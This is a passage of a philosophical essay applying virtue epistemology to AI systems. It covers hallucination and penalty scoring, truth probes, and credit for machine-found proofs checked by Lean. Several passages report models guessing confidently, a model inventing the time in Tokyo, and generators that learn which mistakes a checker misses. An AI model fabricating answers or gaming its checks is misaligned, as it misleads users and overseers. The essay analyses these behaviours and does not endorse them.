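where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that training tends to make small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the others, the classifier will often be wrong, and the model must then produce false dates.

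The proof assumes error-free training text, so models can hallucinate without copying people's mistakes. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong.

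A language model with no information about someone's birthday is calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those equal probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information, but when it has to write a single date, it will nearly always be wrong. It can avoid this error by declining to answer, and later training can teach it to do so.

Grading pulls the other way. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, and an error costs *L* points, then a guess earns on average

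*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

while declining earns 0. Suppose the model is only 20% likely to be right. Under right-or-wrong marking *L* is 0, so the guess gains 0.2 points on average. If an error costs 3 points, the guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. Guessing then pays only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75%.

The flat, sorted and inflated models all score 60 under right-or-wrong marking, so their scores on an ordinary test don't distinguish them. If each error instead loses 3 points and each model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, the flat model answers nothing and scores 0. The sorted model answers the first 50 questions and scores 45 − 15 = 30. The inflated model answers everything and scores 60 − 120 = −60.

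Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined when it judged that its two answers disagreed. This would have caught the three different birthdays, but not an error that a model makes every time. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, because some of the discarded answers were right. A company that chose models by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the remedy. But if a point had been deducted for each error, Gemini's average score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

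The team also told the models how many points they would lose for each error. The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, which is some evidence that they can control when to answer. But without the remedy, all four still answered too often when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Current models

Scores have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the first version launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the October 2026 version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Google's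 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54.

The most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of them. That is about 69% of the questions it failed to get right, the figure that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. If their answers stayed the same, different penalties would produce very different comparisons:

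| Model | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions where it gave a definite answer. If it had declined questions at random, it should have been able to answer about 93% of the rest correctly too, which is implausible because no model in the test got more than 68% of all the questions right. So it very probably declined questions that it would mostly have got wrong. This is good evidence that it can tell what it knows, and that ability deserves credit. Claude Fable 5.1 appears to know more facts but to have less of this ability, or at least to use it less.

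The scores don't show how Gemini 4 Carbon judges whether it knows an answer. It may detect whether it has the relevant fact, or it may rely on the name in the question, the subject or the style. These two methods would give different judgments on questions that sound easy but aren't.

### Truth signals and rewording

Researchers have looked for an internal signal of whether a statement is true, which would be more direct than familiarity. A probe trained on a model's activations can often separate true statements from false ones. If the signal tracks truth, it should persist when the statements are reworded.

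In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models from four families on statements they had altered by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. Earlier studies had mostly trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tried it on another, so a failure might have come from the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered set. If that probe did badly, the true and false statements had become harder to separate inside the model.

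Probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on unaltered statements. The AUC fell as alterations made the text less probable under the model, for every type of probe tested. The drop was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly on an ordinary test. The AUC fell less in some subjects than in others, such as less in sociology than in history, and the subjects with the most familiar wording did not always have the smallest drops. Negation did not lower the AUC. Translation lowered it more than unfamiliarity could explain, since the translated sentences were no less probable under the model than the originals.

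Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. Another possible explanation is that typing errors make a sentence harder to read, so the model may still have the fact but fail to recognise what the sentence claims. A person who knows the capital of Peru might also hesitate over a badly garbled sentence about it. This explanation fits the translations less well, though the machine translator may have introduced mistakes, or the model may have learned fewer facts in French and Spanish. The team also accepts that some of the changes were unnatural. They didn't use ordinary paraphrases because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

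Studies that did use paraphrases had conflicting results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions. The paraphrases only added openings such as "Simply put", so this was an easy test. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) changed the questions more, including by translating them into another language and back. Its probes' scores fell from nearly perfect to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. However, the researchers had trained these models to give wrong answers, so the probes may have detected traces of that training rather than a general signal for truth.

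The best reply to Haller and colleagues comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which compares probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. It re-examines results from 2023, when Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were right 97% of the time and the wording classifier 49%, so shared phrases can't explain the probes' accuracy. But when the researchers trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe for one model was right only 7% of the time, far worse than guessing.

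*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction in its activations that best separated true from false. For factual recall, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles in the early and middle parts of the network. Probes for arithmetic were less affected.

Together these results support crediting some models with a limited ability to distinguish true statements from false ones when the statements are similar in form to ones they have encountered. They aren't evidence of a general truth detector. They also concern signals that researchers can extract but the model itself may not use. Gemini 4 Carbon's refusals could depend on something more reliable than what these probes have found, or on something cruder.

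### Ohlhorst's dual virtues

The philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst argues that a good artificial thinker needs this second level as well as reliable answers. His example in *Virtues for AI* is a program that diagnoses cancer from medical images. If someone gives it black-and-white photographs of the Teletubbies, it may still return a diagnosis. The program may be reliable within its field, but it is not sensitive to its own limits.

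Ohlhorst connects this with the division between virtue reliabilism and virtue responsibilism. Psychologists often divide human thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, controlled ones. On his view, reliabilist virtues are automatic processes that work well, as when someone recognises a face, and responsibilist virtues are controlled processes that work well, including when they monitor the automatic ones. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* applies this to machines. A competent system needs both kinds of virtue, because one with only automatic reliability is limited to the settings where it happens to be reliable, and one with only controlled reasoning would have to work through masses of raw data.

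A machine can have the second kind of virtue in a modest form. Ohlhorst uses Sosa's idea of an auxiliary competence, which puts other competences in a position to work well. His example is an add-on that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. This kind of competence requires no motive or sense of responsibility, so Zagzebski's stricter requirements don't apply. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly lists epistemically virtuous behaviour as a requirement for trust, separate from competence.

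Ohlhorst judged that the chatbots of 2023 were insensitive to their own mistakes. The 2026 scores show that this is no longer true of the best models, at least for short factual questions. His argument for wanting both abilities doesn't depend on that judgment, but it leaves open whether the monitoring has to be slow and controlled. The familiarity signal in Gemma 2 is a by-product of reading a name, and it's as automatic as the recall it regulates. If an automatic monitor picks out the right questions, its speed seems to be no reason to withhold credit.

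### Whether the luck moves up a level

Training also produces a model's ability to judge whether it knows an answer, so one could object that the reliability of this judgment is a matter of luck too. Perhaps the model isn't judging the limits of its knowledge at all, and its confidence only happens to match its accuracy on the questions tested.

In one example, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o science questions along with evidence that reached the right answer by guesswork or a vague memory. Its average confidence was 90%, close to the 93% it had with no evidence, and the team concluded that models fail to recognise unreliable evidence. Yet 88% of its answers were right, so its confidence was much better calibrated than it had been without the evidence. This was because the researchers had designed the evidence so that its guesses were always correct. With ordinary guesses, many of which are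 wrong, the same confidence would have been misplaced. The model was well calibrated only because its confidence happened to suit the test, much as the daylight model's reports happened to match the operators' timetable.

This doesn't mean every self-assessment is lucky. One model might decline when it can't retrieve the particular fact, and another when it doesn't recognise the name. If a test's only hard questions are about obscure people, both models could decline exactly the same ones. Researchers could tell them apart by asking unanswerable questions about celebrities, and questions about obscure people whose one recorded fact the model has learned well. If the first model declines the celebrity questions and answers the others, it has a real ability to tell whether it can retrieve a fact. It may have acquired that ability through a fortunate choice of training questions, but this is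 acquisition luck, which doesn't undermine the credit any more than the lucky seed did in the grammar run.

A critic could then ask how we know the monitor is working in present conditions, and demand a third level to check the second. People would face the same problem. The basketball player judges her range with the eyes she uses to aim and her memories of earlier shots. If she had to assess that judgement before relying on it, then assess the assessment, and so on, she would never shoot.

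Sosa answers the regress in two ways. First, animal knowledge doesn't need approval from a higher level, so the regress can't take away first-level credit. Second, a performer may take some background conditions for granted without negligence, as a basketball player does with the height of the basket. In his 2021 book, Sosa uses this second idea to allow that people like Henry, in the county of fake barns, can have even reflective knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model could deserve second-level credit while taking for granted that a question isn't a trick.

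This stops the regress, but it makes credit depend on which assumptions are reasonable, and those differ between a quiz and a courtroom. A model may reasonably assume that every document in a library was written honestly, but it may be negligent if it assumes the same of strangers' emails.

Sosa also accepts a kind of circularity, in which people use their faculties to learn that those faculties are reliable. He thinks this is harmless, and perhaps it is when the faculties are in fact good. But a poor judge can use the same method and wrongly conclude that their judgment is reliable. When a model's answers and its confidence come from the same weights, one false association can produce both a wrong date and high confidence in it. People have the same weakness, which is one reason they ask someone else to check their work.

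## A mathematical prover working with a proof checker

Mathematicians can double-check their work with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used a checker called Lean on proofs that their models had found and no person had. Anyone who sees Lean accept a proof has an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it is less obvious whether the credit belongs to the model, the checker or the two together.

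### Two problems and who solved them

The first result is about waves. Ripples that start in a ring and travel inwards meet at the centre and form a tall spike that disappears an instant later. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that such extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than in the worst case. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) places it at the top of a tower of four conjectures, each of which implies the one below. The Kakeya conjecture, at the bottom, is about how large a set must be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

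People had already solved parts of the problem. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, using a new auxiliary differential equation. According to the summary of OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, in IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), the company had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. It then asked outside experts how to release the result and, on their advice, published both versions.

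The second result is about puzzles like planning a difficult guest list, a comparison Port uses in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*. One uncle will come only if another stays at home, a friend will come only if her partner does, and the host wants to know whether any list satisfies everyone. With ten possible guests, there are 1,024 possible lists. With 266, there are more lists than atoms in the known universe. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition has three alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann comes, Bob stays at home, or Carl comes".

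The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of guests and δ is some fixed positive number. A 2^o(*n*) algorithm refutes this because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, if the exponent were √*n*, multiplying the number of guests by a hundred would multiply the exponent by only ten.

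OpenAI's model had a written refutation on 16 October, and the company had a Lean version the next day. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published their proofs in ordinary language and in Lean.

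People still contributed to the result produced with "no human input". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis about 25 years earlier, other people wrote the mathematics that the model learned from, and engineers trained it. Anthropic describes the division of labour more fully for another Claude result, a new bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it worked in much greater depth, coordinating about 60 subagents over a day and a half.

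### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

To use Lean, a person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small central program accepts the proof only if every step applies one of its rules, regardless of persuasive wording or the author's reputation.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is no largest prime number. The statement should be that for every number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*. If the author leaves out "greater than *n*", the statement is only that for every *n* there is a prime, and Lean will accept a one-line proof that gives the number 2 every time. That proof is valid, but it doesn't show that there is no largest prime. Definitions can cause the same problem. Lean's subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0,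 and a familiar-looking formula may not mean what its author expects.

Anthropic gave a similar warning when Claude proved a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statements in the formal files, but not that those statements capture everything in the paper. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* adds that Anthropic's instructions describe a further check with nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently. This protects against a bug in Lean but not against a badly chosen statement, because both programs check the same statement.

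Such gaps occur. The Lean version of OpenAI's 3-SAT result certifies a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who uses the stronger one is relying on the written argument. The mismatch was larger for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI solved in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who study the paper are studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

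A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers dwells on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step without comment, and that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. Impagliazzo told AFP that the thought process a human solver shares is often more valuable than the solution (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). These are good reasons to want better explanations, but a model can find a valid proof and still explain it badly.

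### A generator that is usually wrong

Suppose a model, the generator, produces a correct proof in 2% of its attempts. A checker passes every correct attempt and 0.1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 2,000 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 98,000 wrong attempts, 98 pass. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

P(right | accepted) = 2,000 / (2,000 + 98) ≈ 95%

The checker multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by 1,000, but the result also depends on the odds it starts with:

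| Generator's correct attempts | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.002% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |

The 95% reliability therefore belongs to the generator and checker together. With a much worse generator, the same checker would accept mostly wrong answers, and without the checker, the same generator would be wrong 98% of the time. The last row could describe a generator that has learned which mistakes the checker misses. Repeating the check may not help, because a wrong answer that passes due to a faulty formal statement will pass every time. This is why Reynolds asks whether a check is independent of the original error.

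The pair also does well on the safety condition, because a good checker given a correct statement would almost never accept a bad proof of another theorem. The generator alone does poorly, because its next proof will probably be wrong, like the next sum on Mathema's random calculator.

However, the checker and the generator explain different things. The user received a right answer instead of a wrong one mainly because the checker rejected 97,902 wrong attempts, but there was a right answer to receive because the generator had produced one. A checker produces no proofs itself, and random typing wouldn't give it any to accept. With a keyboard of 50 characters, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 characters, and only a minute share of them could be proofs of anything interesting. A 2% success rate is low, but it is vastly better than chance.

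Sosa's definition of competence requires success to be very likely. A generator that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts can meet this requirement if the task is to find a proof within a given number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 is correct is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But this ability is of little use without a checker, because the incorrect attempts may look just as convincing as the correct ones.

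*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had its model try about 4,000 problems before its release of 6 October. The company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. If each family answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. A celebrated proof may therefore be the only success among many attempts, so an estimate of the model's ability has to include the failures.

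### Finding a route and proving it the shortest

Certifying an answer can take more than a year after it is found. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the map could confirm that it was 855,597 units long, but nobody knew whether a shorter route existed. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they closed the remaining 69-unit gap, proving that his route was the shortest. The computation would have taken a single machine about 85 years.

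Helsgaun's route was already the shortest when he found it. The later proof explains how we know this, but not why the route was so good, so the credit for finding it belongs to Helsgaun and his method. Proving that the route was the shortest took more work than finding it. For formal proofs it is usually the reverse, because checking a complete proof is routine and finding one is hard. The prover still gets the credit for finding the proof, and the checker's work explains how we know the proof is correct.

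OpenAI had the written proof of local smoothing on 18 October, a day before the Lean version. If the written proof was already correct, the later check couldn't have made it correct. Lean might deserve more of the credit if the model had used it to discard earlier attempts, or had repaired gaps in the argument while translating it. The two dates don't rule this out, and the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that a translated proof can differ from the original. Even then, the model would have made the repairs, and Lean would have shown where they were needed.

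### Checkers in training and in use

A checker can also help before anyone asks the model a question. In training with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at problems that a program can mark, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes a weight *w* to

*w* + η·(*r* − *r̄*)·∂ln *P*/∂*w*

where *P* is the probability the model gave to that attempt, *r* is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, *r̄* is the average mark on the problem, and η sets the size of the step. If 2 attempts out of 100 pass, *r̄* is 0.02. Each success then gets a strong push upwards (0.98) and each failure a slight push downwards (0.02).

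Suppose this raises the generator's success rate from 2% to 60%, and the rate stays at 60% after the engineers remove the checker, because the corrections have changed the model's weights. The new successes are then creditable to the model. The checker is part of how the model acquired the ability, like the labels used to train the handle model to read valves. If the checker had only been filtering answers, the success rate would have fallen back to 2% without it. An evaluator can therefore find out where the reliability comes from by measuring the success rate with the checker off.

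The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes something close to this test, which OpenAI ran in 2025. An experimental model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without internet, code or other tools, and three former winners graded its written proofs. OpenAI attributed the result partly to advances in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It disclosed few details, so a formal checker may have played no part. But whatever graded the model's attempts in training was absent when it solved the Olympiad problems, so the ability must have been in the model.

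What a model learns from a checker depends on what the checker grades. If the program only compares the final number with an answer key, training will reinforce bad arguments that happen to end in the right number, and the model may become good at reaching answers without becoming good at proving them. A checker for complete proofs prevents this, although it can still reward a proof of the wrong statement.

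### Spreading the credit

Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, argues that credit for one person's knowledge often extends to other people. He uses Pritchard's condition that a person's success must be creditable to them to a significant degree, but not necessarily for the most part. This leaves some credit for a speaker whose word they take and for the people behind an instrument.

His main example of instrument use is an astronomer who finds a satellite with a telescope. If the telescope were broken, any true belief the astronomer formed about the satellite's position would be true only by accident. The telescope therefore explains why his belief is true, which seems to be a problem for a theory that requires the knower's own ability to explain it. Palermos replies that the telescope is part of the astronomer's cognitive system while he is using it. The two interact continuously,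 because each adjustment the astronomer makes changes what he sees, which guides his next adjustment.

The astronomer gets significant credit for using the telescope well. The rest goes to the telescope's makers and to the generations of opticians, machinists and mathematicians whose work the makers used. Palermos gives none to the telescope because he holds that only intentional agents can receive credit. He compares this to Formula One, which has championships for drivers and for the teams that build the cars, but not for the cars.

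This view gives people all the credit for the local smoothing proof, but it is hard to identify anyone who was in control. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in its 6 October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has cautioned against accepting such claims until others can use the model and replicate the results. If OpenAI's claim is accurate, the person who typed the prompt did not interact with the model as the astronomer does with his telescope, so by Palermos's own criterion the model was not part of that person's cognitive system.

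The person who typed the prompt is more like someone in another of Palermos's examples, who knows nothing about the Higgs boson and gets an anonymous call from Peter Higgs saying that it exists. Palermos thinks this person wouldn't know that it exists, because they did nothing to ensure that the report was reliable. But someone with a new proof who reads the formal statement carefully and then sees Lean accept the proof can know that the theorem is true. They deserve credit for checking it, though not for finding the proof.

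The engineers who trained the model have a stronger claim to the credit, but the model chose the auxiliary equation, and that choice is what needs explaining. An account of how OpenAI trained the model wouldn't explain why the equation works, whereas a telescope's makers can explain how its lenses bring a satellite into view.

Palermos limits credit to intentional agents partly so that we needn't credit daylight whenever someone sees a tree. That is sensible, but a model's contribution is much more specific, because the model supplies the particular steps that solve the problem. His notion of credit is also close to responsibility, which may well belong only to people. Under Sosa's notion, even a puppet can get credit for its smooth hinges, and the model can get credit for finding the proof while people remain responsible for what they do with it.

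Who gets academic credit for a discovery is a separate question from what explains it. OpenAI has said it won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The experts who explain the computer science and physics results will get credit for their own write-ups, and will have to make sure the results acknowledge the earlier work the models used.

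### Whether the competence belongs to the practice

One could go further than Palermos and hold that the competence belongs to the whole practice that trains and validates the model, rather than to the model alone. Mathematicians wrote the texts it learned from, posed the conjecture, developed the definitions that Lean uses and decided what counts as a proof. Without this work, nobody could recognise the model's output as a success.

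The view is right that the model could not have acquired its ability without the practice. But mathematicians had been working on local smoothing for 35 years, and by 2025 they had the conjecture, the earlier theorems and Lean, but not the proof this model produced. If OpenAI had replaced the model with a much weaker one and kept everything else, there would probably have been no proof to check. If it had replaced Lean with another sound checker, the written proof would have been the same. The model therefore explains why this attempt succeeded.

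Another difficulty, which Reynolds raises about correction, is that a practice without limits belongs to every model equally. A model that can't do long division learned from the same mathematical tradition and could send its work to the same checker. If the competence belonged to the tradition, we couldn't say one model was better at mathematics than another. The practice view is more convincing about the community's acceptance of a theorem, which depends on people agreeing about definitions, reading the formal statement and trusting the checker for good reasons.

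### New proofs and old techniques

Recall can't fully explain a proof that nobody had written before, though it can explain why a model gets the date of the Tay Bridge collapse right. A shortcut is also unlikely to explain such a proof. The daylight model had only two possible answers, whereas a mistake in any of thousands of places can invalidate a long proof, and nothing as simple as daylight predicts which step will be valid next. One new and correct proof of a hard theorem is therefore much better evidence of ability than one correct label on a photograph.

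A new proof can still contain a lot of recall. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using algebraic number theory, whose tools had been standard for decades but seemed far removed from plane geometry.

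The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports two mathematicians' explanations for why people had missed it. Thomas Bloom thinks a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, expect Erdős to be wrong, want to extend the construction to other number systems, and know a rather specialised theory. Will Sawin points out that the obvious way to extend the grid, which is to take larger and larger pieces of one number system, only gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. It probably learned the tools from people's writing, but this use of them was new.

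Some steps may be less original than the theorem. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points out that a passage in one of the company's proofs closely resembles part of a paper from about ten years earlier, which the proof doesn't cite. In the Navier–Stokes case, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. If a crucial idea came from someone else, that person deserves the credit for it, but the model can still deserve credit for completing the proof.

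Later successes help to show that a proof wasn't a fluke. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a comment saying that after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, two other models, Sol and Fable, proved one of them, the existence of nonsofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. Knowing that a problem has a solution helps considerably, so this doesn't show that Sol or Fable would have picked out the problem themselves. But it does suggest that the ability to prove the theorem is fairly robust once someone has chosen the question.

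### Questions that no program can check

OpenAI (2026) summarised a conversation in which the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen agreed that AI can help with neglected mathematical problems, especially where verification is strong. A formal checker isn't always necessary. Outside mathematicians checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and OpenAI says the disproof came from a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. This is some evidence that the underlying ability is broad. But mathematicians share an unusually clear standard for when an argument is correct, which most fields lack.

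Suppose a model offers 50 explanations of why the Tay Bridge fell, and only one is right. If these were attempted proofs, the proof checker Lean could reject the invalid ones. No program can do this for the explanations, and the surviving evidence may not be enough for an engineer to do it either. A person who picks an explanation at random has a 2% chance of being right, even if the model has an excellent record of proving theorems.

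Training has the same problem. Without a program that can recognise the right explanation, engineers might reward the model for explanations that readers rate highly. This will reinforce whatever readers find convincing, and they may prefer a vivid story about a storm to a correct but dull one about badly cast iron.

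## Human abilities compared with trained ones

An engineer who studies the collapse of the Tay Bridge may be able to tell a good explanation from a vivid one, but she didn't give herself that ability. She inherited her eyes and brain, other people taught her about cast iron, and she works in surroundings that suit her skills. If an AI system's successes belong to its makers because they trained it, hers seem to belong to natural selection, her parents and her teachers. Anyone who wants to credit her but not the system has to find some other difference between them.

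### Knowledge that nobody worked for

Lackey uses innate knowledge to make a similar point about people. Suppose babies are born believing that solid objects can't pass through each other. The belief is true and may well count as knowledge. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey argues in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* that a person is unlikely to deserve credit for such knowledge. Natural selection or some other evolutionary process best explains why the baby is right, and the baby's own faculties explain very little.

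Riggs's distinction between praise and attributability partly answers this objection, since knowledge can be attributable to a baby without the baby deserving praise. Vaesen (2011) adds in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* that the objection works only for people who accept that innate knowledge exists, which is controversial.

An innate belief, if there is such a thing, is different from an innate ability. The baby's belief about solid objects resembles a language model's date for the Tay Bridge. The baby holds the belief and uses it, but whatever made it correct happened to her ancestors. Her eyesight also evolved, but when she sees that a ball has rolled to the left, her eyes are responding to this ball, and no ancestor settled the answer in advance. Evolution explains why she can see, but she is right about the ball because she sees it. Swampman, who has no ancestors, seems able to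 see as well as anyone. Similarly, training explains why a network can add on a clock with 113 hours, but its answers are right because it adds.

### Bad moods and unanimous crowds

Human abilities also depend heavily on circumstances. Mark Alfano has turned this into a challenge to virtue epistemology, known as epistemic situationism. He presents three claims that can't all be true:

- Nearly everyone knows quite a lot.
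- Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because trivial and irrelevant features of a situation affect them strongly.
- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue.

The evidence for the second claim comes from psychology. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone hardly ever got it wrong. But when everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. They went along much less often if even one other person gave the right answer.

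Mood also affects how well people solve problems. In another experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People who had just watched a few minutes of comedy found it far more often than people who had watched a neutral film.

Alfano also points to heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to reach quick answers. One of them, the recognition heuristic, leads people to judge that a city they have heard of is bigger than one they haven't. This resembles the signal for familiar names in Gemma 2. Both work well only when familiarity correlates with the fact in question.

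Abrol Fairweather and Carlos Montemayor reply that the dispositions are better than they look, since heuristics can be more reliable than the formal methods people tend to misuse. Robert Roberts and Ryan West accept the findings but think people should learn to watch for their natural defects. Alfano and Joshua Skorburg also accept them, and propose improving the surroundings so that the names people recognise are a better guide to the facts. This would make the heuristic more reliable without changing the person who uses it, much as punctual operators helped the daylight model at the water plant.

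John Turri goes further and denies that knowledge requires reliability, since other achievements don't. A good baseball player gets a hit in about three of ten official attempts, yet we credit those hits to skill. Turri also found that about 80% of people attributed knowledge to a person in a story about perception or memory, whether that person was usually right or right only one time in ten. If he is right, Sosa's definition of competence is too demanding for both people and machines, and an ability needs only to explain the particular success, however often it fails. This standard suits the mathematical prover, which may need many attempts, but meeting it gives a user no reason to rely on the system's next answer.

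Marchal and colleagues judge that current models' epistemically virtuous behaviour is still limited and brittle. If Alfano's evidence is sound, much human behaviour of this kind is too. A lucky origin and a dependence on suitable conditions therefore can't distinguish human abilities from trained ones, although the two kinds of ability may differ in how narrow those conditions are.

### Love of truth and indifference to it

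Motive is a more promising difference. Zagzebski requires a lasting motive to reach the truth, which is hard to identify in a language model. Zharov (2026), in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, argues that a person who lies violates her own standards, whereas a model just generates text and has no standard that favours true sentences over false ones. He accepts that a model may say "I don't know" at the right moment, but calls this an imitation of honesty.

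According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Pritchard holds that the abilities behind knowledge may be innate or acquired, but that virtues such as humility and conscientiousness involve a desire for truth. These virtues take motivation, effort and reflection, so people can't leave them to technology as they leave sums to a calculator.

A harsher version of the complaint is that chatbots produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar has to track the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and only wants to make an impression. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies this idea to models trained on human ratings. In 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it gave an exact time although it had no clock. When questioned, it admitted that it couldn't know. DeVilling argues that this happens because raters reward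 confident, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so nothing in the reward represents truth. He calls this "bullshit without bullshitter" because he doesn't think the model has intentions.

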